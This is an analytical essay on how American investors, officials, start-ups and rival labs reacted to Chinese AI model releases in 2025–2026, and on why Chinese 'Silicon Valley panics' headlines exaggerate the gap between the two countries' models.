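Reports that the administration might ban Chinese open-weight models frightened many people in the industry more than K3 had. In late July the newly formed Little Tech Association wrote to President Trump and his officials on behalf of nearly 200 start-ups, opposing a broad ban. Suhail Doshi, one of the founders involved, predicted that hundreds of companies would "instantly die" if they lost access to the models. A White House official dismissed the reports as "baseless speculation", according to The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back*.

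The Chinese model K3 prompted real fear in Silicon Valley, but the founders were afraid of their own government and of having to pay Anthropic's prices. Headlines about Silicon Valley panicking over K3 get their position backwards.

Larger companies made a similar case on 24 July in the open-weights letter led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, notes that the letter appeals to American competitiveness and mentions neither China nor Moonshot. The letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, also opposes "sweeping restrictions" on techniques that matter for innovation. 吕 reads this as a defence of distillation, which would make it a reply of sorts to Kratsios's post two days earlier.

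Nvidia's support for open models dates back to at least March, when, 吕 reports, it told the US securities regulator that it planned to spend $26 billion on them over five years. Nvidia benefits from this support because more open models mean more customers for its chips.

By early August the letter had 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They included Amazon and OpenAI, which signed later. OpenAI's signature complicates the usual picture of OpenAI and Anthropic as a united camp of closed-model developers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had already told Fortune (2026) on 23 July that he did not support a ban.

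#### The rival labs

The companies whose best models K3 nearly matched had more reason to panic than anyone else in the US. Gordon reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had not expected a Chinese lab to come this close for another six months. The following Monday, an analyst at the trading firm IG estimated that the combined valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic had fallen by $314 billion. Both companies were still preparing to go public, so the figure does not come from a market price.

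吕 treats Anthropic's next release as a response to K3. On 24 July, eight days after K3, the company launched Opus 5, which it described as close to Fable 5 in performance at half the price. The timing fits, but a lab can't develop a model like that in eight days, and American prices were already falling. The contributor to 钛媒体 dates the price war to 9 July, a week before K3, when OpenAI, xAI and Meta all released new models. OpenAI's came in three tiers, with the cheapest priced at a fifth of the best. K3 probably added to the existing pressure on Anthropic.

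#### The case that the reaction was overdone

Patrick Moorhead, a technology analyst, called the response to K3 an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one after R1. He still thought K3 threatened Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, but could be good for other parts of the industry (O'Brien, 2026, *A Chinese Pink Floyd fan is giving Claude and Chat their own*).

Max Weinbach of the research firm Creative Strategies said K3 is so large that running it well takes racks of Nvidia's newest hardware, at $4 million to $6 million each. If so, selling Nvidia shares because of K3 made little sense. Moonshot itself claimed less for K3 than the headlines did. Ji and Pedone quote the company's admission of "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the two best American models.

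Stratechery gives the fullest argument that the American labs will be fine. It notes that open models are free to download but still cost money to run, because each answer uses computing power. The cost of an answer depends on how many tokens (the chunks of text a model processes) it takes. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens, against $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it reportedly needs significantly more tokens, which cancels the price advantage.

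If several models can do the same job, intelligence becomes a commodity like oil, and its market price settles near the costs of the most expensive supplier that customers still need. If three suppliers can produce at $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and customers need all three, everyone charges about $20 and the cheapest supplier earns $10 on each unit. Stratechery expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be the cheap suppliers, because they run their models at enormous scale and have had months to make them more efficient before anyone else catches up. In this view, their high prices in July 2026 reflected a shortage of computing power, and both companies could afford to cut prices later.

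The argument's weak point is its assumption about costs, since outsiders can't see what either side pays to produce an answer. Stratechery also doesn't dispute the headlines' account of the mood, as it treats the panic as real but mistaken. The same article asks why the model makers "seem so panicked" and suggests, among other reasons, that they had grown used to charging high prices to fund the training of their next models.

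Many Americans were pleased. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs Arena, said K3 might be "the single biggest release of the year". Russ Salakhutdinov, who supervised Moonshot's founder Yang Zhilin at Carnegie Mellon University, congratulated his former student on a huge win for open source.

### Qwen3.8-Max, July 2026

Alibaba released a preview of Qwen3.8-Max on Sunday 19 July, three days after K3, and described it as second only to Fable 5. It had 2.4 trillion parameters, nearly as many as K3. The clearest market response was a rise of as much as 5.4% in Alibaba's shares the next day, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Stratechery.

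It is hard to find an American reaction to Qwen3.8-Max alone. The Daily Upside's *Moonshot, Alibaba Train Spotlight on AI's Affordability* describes the two companies' models as a "one-two punch" that had rattled the industry, and the $314 billion estimate came out on the same Monday. But Moonshot's release had already caused the alarm, and the Qwen preview had had only one day, too little time to add much. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 1.5% that day on a report about a new chip. Later in the month, American coverage mostly treated Qwen3.8-Max as a sign of policy, because Alibaba had kept its best models closed earlier in the year but, after a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source, now planned to open this one.

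### DeepSeek-V4, April 2026

DeepSeek's V4, the successor to R1 and V3, "didn't shock markets quite as much as its predecessor", Gordon writes. If Chinese releases shocked the US as regularly as the headlines suggest, V4 should have done so. DeepSeek was the most famous name in Chinese AI, and people had waited a long time for V4. The model was cheap, at $0.87 per million output tokens by July, and it could run on Huawei processors, which ought to have worried Nvidia's shareholders more than anything about R1.

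According to 钛媒体's contributor, DeepSeek then released the finished version of V4 on 16 July, with new peak and off-peak prices. Americans first saw K3 that same Thursday. When Gordon surveyed Chinese AI the next day, he described V4 as an April launch and didn't mention the new version.

Developers used V4 anyway, and by 29 July a fast version, V4 Flash, was among the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can switch between models. 吕 found that all five were Chinese. OpenRouter leaves out most of the traffic of the big American labs, which serve customers directly, so the ranking doesn't show that V4 is more popular than ChatGPT. But Americans did begin using V4 in their work, as they had the K2 series, without a market crash.

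### Verdict for each release

| Release | Who in the US reacted | How soon | To what | Was "Silicon Valley overnight" true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 20 January 2025 | Investors, above all; analysts earlier | Analysts in a day, investors in a week | The fear that cheap models would reduce demand for chips | The shock was true, "overnight" was false |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | Researchers and developers | Weeks for the excitement, months for products | A capable open model at a low price | False: people were interested, not alarmed |
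| Kimi K3, 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing) | All four groups, in different directions | Investors and Sacks in a day, Kratsios in six days, start-ups and companies by late July | The model's scores and price, then the threat of a ban | Largely true, but the market fall had other causes and many people welcomed the model |
| Qwen3.8-Max preview, 19 July 2026 | Investors and the press | The next day | Mostly K3, with Qwen as the second example | Doubtful: the alarm had started before the release |
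| DeepSeek-V4, April 2026 | Developers, and few investors | Gradually, over months | Price and usefulness | False |

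## Criticism inside China and the effect on views of the AI race

In July 2018, People's Daily Online ran three commentaries against what it called boastful and arrogant writing (浮夸自大文风). They already described most of the faults of these headlines. *Mendacious, Hyperbolic & Fatuous* (Barmé, 2018) translates all three. An editors' note at the start listed the styles then in fashion: 跪求体 ("begging on bended knee"), 哭晕体 ("crying until you faint") and 吓尿体 ("wetting yourself with fear").

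*Don't You Know How to Write?*, signed with the pen name Lin Feng, gives "America is scared" (美国害怕了), "Japan is scared silly" (日本吓傻了) and "Europe regrets it" (欧洲后悔了) as typical headlines. It attributes such claims to writers generalising from a few successes, exaggerating beyond the evidence, or magnifying a few words from abroad (国外的只言片语). The last method is re-imported praise, which is how one marketer's post became the Qwen panic.

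*Do the Chinese Lack Self-confidence?* argues partly that Chinese boasts do harm abroad, because claims that China has overtaken American technology give foreigners a reason to fear China. The commentary calls this "threatening China" rather than a "China threat". The South China Morning Post's *US 'so scared' of China's progress?* reports that the series appeared during an escalating trade dispute with the US over Beijing's high-tech industrial policies, and this timing suggests a diplomatic motive.

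*Style is Anything but Trivial* argues that such articles do harm within China because their readers lose sight of the real gap (看不到真实差距) between China and other countries. Zhengzhou Daily (2018), a city newspaper, printed the piece on 6 July.

The commentaries put much of the blame on self-media. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism, pointed out that the state broadcaster CCTV had produced one of the criticized headlines, about China's many "world firsts", and that official news sites had shared it. The group also said that People's Daily didn't mention the Party's own demand for positive news. Some readers were harsher, including one quoted by Barmé who traced the style back to the Party media's false harvest figures in the Great Leap Forward. These comments reached Barmé through New Tang Dynasty TV, a broadcaster hostile to the Party, so they aren't a fair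 sample of opinion, but the CCTV example supports them.

The style persisted. "America is scared" and "this time the Americans really are frantic" appeared eight years apart and have almost the same grammar, including the final 了. The Global Times, which People's Daily owns, put "Qwen panic" in a headline in 2025.

### Rules for a different problem

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued rules for self-media in July 2023. Caixin's *China Strengthens Rules for 'Self' Media* (2023) reports that platforms bear the main responsibility for vetting accounts and dealing with violations. Accounts must identify their sources when they post about current affairs, public policy or events in society. The Global Times reported that accounts can permanently lose the right to gain followers or make money if they frequently exploit hot topics.

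In principle, that penalty targets the commercial motive. But most of the eleven headlines in the earlier table came from established media, which the self-media rules don't cover. A headline can also exaggerate even when the article names its source, as Guancha's did with Ion Stoica's estimate.

The regulator's campaigns in 2026 had other targets:

- Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) describes four months of action against disinformation made with AI and low-grade "digital swill".
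- MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) lists unlabelled AI content, missing sources and undisclosed fiction as the offences.
- Sinocism's *Notice on Launching the "Clear and Bright" Special Campaign* (2026) translates an order against "malicious hyping" of information about companies.

The order about companies seems the most relevant, but its stated purpose is to improve the business environment, so the regulator was probably targeting hostile stories. Alibaba is unlikely to complain about a story claiming that its model frightened Silicon Valley.

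### Critics in the technology press

钛媒体, which published "All Silicon Valley goes for broke", also ran strong criticism of AI hype in 2026. *大模型榜单，能不能信？* (2026) ("Can you trust the AI leaderboards?") begins with an unwritten industry rule that a company may hold its launch event late but must always announce a leaderboard victory.

Its main example is an American model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which came second in April 2025 on LMArena (now called Arena), a ranking based on users' votes between two anonymous answers. Researchers then found that Meta had privately tested at least 27 variants and published only the best result. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd.

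The article also explains how a company can train for a test. It can use the original questions or close copies, or it can identify the knowledge the questions require and generate new exercises on each point. 曾小健, who works on overseas expansion for an American AI company, compared this to putting a stove beside a thermometer, so that it measures the heat of the stove instead of the temperature of the room.

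*AI行业告别“最强模型”崇拜* ("The AI industry bids farewell to 'strongest model' worship"), published on 钛媒体 a week after Kimi K3's release, argued that which model is strongest matters less when a new one can overtake the leaders within months. It said buyers should ask which model finishes a task quickly, reliably and cheaply, and described K3 as the best value rather than the strongest. Although it criticized hype, the article opened with the familiar story that American AI stocks had met another "DeepSeek moment".

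By November, *从“交卷”到“交差”，大模型撞上“发布膨胀”* (2026), also on 钛媒体, was criticizing "release inflation", in which companies launch models to meet a schedule and users notice less and less difference. The article is mostly about OpenAI and Google. It describes a developer who asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had excellent test scores, to rewrite a programming tool. After seven days, the tool ran 56% slower than before.

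These writers object to hype in general. An engineer known only as H, who leads an open-source AI project at one of China's largest technology companies, criticizes Chinese overconfidence more directly. In *Topology of "China AI"*, a 2025 interview with Afra Wang, he said that when Meta's superintelligence project ran into trouble, many people in China decided that Meta's AI was finished. Chinese media often gloat too early over setbacks at OpenAI or Meta.

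H thinks this misunderstands how Silicon Valley works. One company can beat another, but new ones keep appearing, so nobody can defeat the whole industry. He also thinks Chinese observers underestimate the depth of American talent and treat DeepSeek's success as a final victory, although American products were still substantially more reliable. H is one anonymous engineer, and Wang says she edited and restructured their conversation. But he follows both industries closely, and his first point is a good objection to headlines claiming that "all Silicon Valley" is panicking.

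### In defence of the boasting

H also gives the best reason to sympathise with the headlines. After DeepSeek's breakthrough, he saw American engineers dismiss Chinese work as theft or illegitimate copying, a reaction he and his colleagues jokingly call "American Copeism". He thinks this reaction hurts Americans too, because they don't study techniques they have dismissed as stolen.

Readers who have heard for years that Chinese engineers only copy will enjoy hearing that Americans are worried. The worry was sometimes real, as it was among investors after R1 and in the White House after K3.

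This is a better defence of the pride than of the wording. A writer can answer the charge of copying by explaining what the engineers did. 吕, for example, reports that K3 contains 896 specialised sub-networks, or "experts", but activates only 16 at a time, which saves computing power. The phrase "Silicon Valley panics" includes none of this detail. It also makes American opinion the measure of a Chinese model's quality, which weakens the show of confidence.

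### One score for the whole gap

The headlines and their articles can mislead readers about the AI race even when each number has a source. In its "Qwen panic" report, the Global Times cited Stanford's 2025 AI Index as showing a gap of just 0.3% between the best American and Chinese models, or "close to level" (接近抹平), but didn't name the test behind the figure.

The figure is the gap on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, at the end of 2024. For the same date, Stanford's index also gives gaps of 1.6 percentage points on MATH (competition mathematics), 3.7 on HumanEval (programming) and 8.1 on MMMU (questions that combine text and images). A year earlier, the four gaps had ranged from 13.5 to 31.6 points. Chinese models had caught up a great deal, but the newspaper reported only the smallest gap, which was almost a year old by then.

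MMLU was also a poor test for the purpose. According to the 钛媒体 article on leaderboards, the top models had long since passed 90%. Two models that both score above 90% are always less than ten points apart, even if they differ widely on harder work.

### Part of a cost for the whole cost

DeepSeek's V3 became famous for costing about $5.6 million to train. DeepSeek calculated this figure in its technical report by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The company said the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. That is a reasonable estimate for one run, but a newcomer would have to spend more to build the model.

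Viola Zhou, who covers Chinese technology for the news site Rest of World, told the Columbia Journalism Review that DeepSeek had bought Nvidia chips early and had its own stockpile. She also said it built on research that Silicon Valley had done with a lot of chips.

In a more extreme example, the Global Times reported that a Stanford team under Li Fei-Fei had built a "top" reasoning model, s1, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 for less than $50. That sum covers only fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model. The team used 1,000 example problems and ran 16 chips for 26 minutes. Alibaba had already paid to train Qwen, and the worked answers to the problems came from a Google model. The result is still interesting because it shows how little extra training a good model needs to reason better.

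Low token prices can mislead users in the same way, since they don't guarantee that a task will be cheap. In October 2026, 钛媒体 described a developer who wanted to support Chinese models and subscribed to Kimi for 199 yuan a month. A single coding job of about six hours used 30% of the month's allowance.

The article also cites tests by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that valued the usage included in each subscription at the company's own list prices. Anthropic's $200 plan provided usage worth up to 62.6 times its price, compared with 6.7 times for Kimi's $199 plan. These multiples measure the size of each discount, not which company is cheapest, but they mean that comparing list prices alone overstates the Chinese models' price advantage. The Chinese models could still be cheaper for occasional use or for a company that wants to run a model on its own machines.

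### Usage for capability

As of 29 July 2026, the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top ten had handled 108.73 trillion tokens, more than four times the American models' 24.67 trillion. 吕 introduced these figures as revealing "the truth" of the contest (揭示了这场博弈的真相). Two paragraphs later, 吕 added that OpenRouter misses most of the big labs' direct traffic.

American firms' shift toward Chinese models is still important. *China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens American firms used on OpenRouter in one week of July. The share had been below 10% in early 2025, according to 吕.

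But a token count measures volume, so a model that needs twice as many tokens for the same job appears twice as popular, and a thousand easy jobs can outweigh one hard one. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, gives Kimi its "lower-level work", its technology chief told Gordon. Companies give Kimi such work because it is cheap and good enough, so the ranking is strong evidence of value for money but weak evidence of which country has the best model.

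### A headline ahead of its article

An unnamed expert in the Global Times report thought the US still led at the frontier by 6 to 12 months. The expert thought China was ahead in value for money and in how fast it turned models into products, but listed weaknesses including a fragile supply of computing hardware. Even the head of Alibaba's Qwen team said American companies led in data centres, model capability and closed products.

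The reporters deserve credit for including all this. But most people who scroll past a headline never read the expert's comments, and those who share it spread the word "panic" without the expert's figure of 6 to 12 months.

### How large is the gap?

| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | Stanford's AI Index | 0.3 to 8.1 points, depending on the test |
| November 2025 | Artificial Analysis, cited by the Global Times | Kimi K2 Thinking in third place |
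| November 2025 | Unnamed expert in the Global Times | 6 to 12 months at the frontier |
| July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, cited by 钛媒体 | Kimi K3 in third place, with 57 points |
| July 2026 | Ion Stoica, in Guancha | Perhaps two or three months, for open models |
| July 2026 | Unnamed Anthropic executive, in Guancha | 6 to 12 months |
| July 2026 | Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, cited by 吕 | 15% to 20% |

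The estimates use different units, and some are hard to interpret. Zhou Hongyi's percentage is not based on any stated test. A Moonshot model ranked third in both November 2025 and July 2026, but a rank doesn't show how far a model is behind the leader. The Anthropic executive also had a commercial reason to believe in a long lead.

Still, a Chinese expert and an American executive independently estimated the gap at 6 to 12 months, and even Stoica's much shorter estimate puts the Chinese models behind. In mid-2026 they probably trailed by months rather than years. The gap was probably larger on long, complicated jobs, where the "strongest model" article concedes that the top closed models were more stable.

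Any such figure goes out of date quickly. Between late September and late November, Google released four versions of Gemini 4, according to the article on release inflation, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. K3 placed third in July against older competitors.

### Two audiences, one contest

Western journalists also encourage the idea that China and the US are fighting over AI. Viola Zhou told CJR that mainstream reporters commonly assume every Chinese business, and even every individual, acts to compete with America. On X, she found DeepSeek's researchers discussing technical problems with their American counterparts and treating their model as a scientific advance. Many of the entrepreneurs she covers want to stay out of the "tech war" because they would like to do business in the US.

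American reporters can also get the scale wrong. Gordon writes that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after K3's release, though the chip index fell only 1.6%. The $600 billion figure is suspiciously close to Nvidia's loss after R1, and more than five times the figure in the Chinese article on "strongest model" worship.

Chinese and American coverage can reinforce each other. A Chinese editor translates an American article about fear of China, and the resulting boast gives Americans who see it another reason to be afraid. People's Daily warned about this second effect in 2018.

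The headlines' effect on Chinese readers' beliefs is harder to establish. The 2018 commentators asserted that boastful writing distorts the national mentality, and H described overconfidence among people he knows, but neither measured anyone's beliefs. Even where readers are overconfident, the headlines may not be the cause, because people who already think China is winning may be more likely to click on them. A researcher could test for an effect by showing similar groups of readers different headlines for the same article, then asking each group who leads in AI and by how much.
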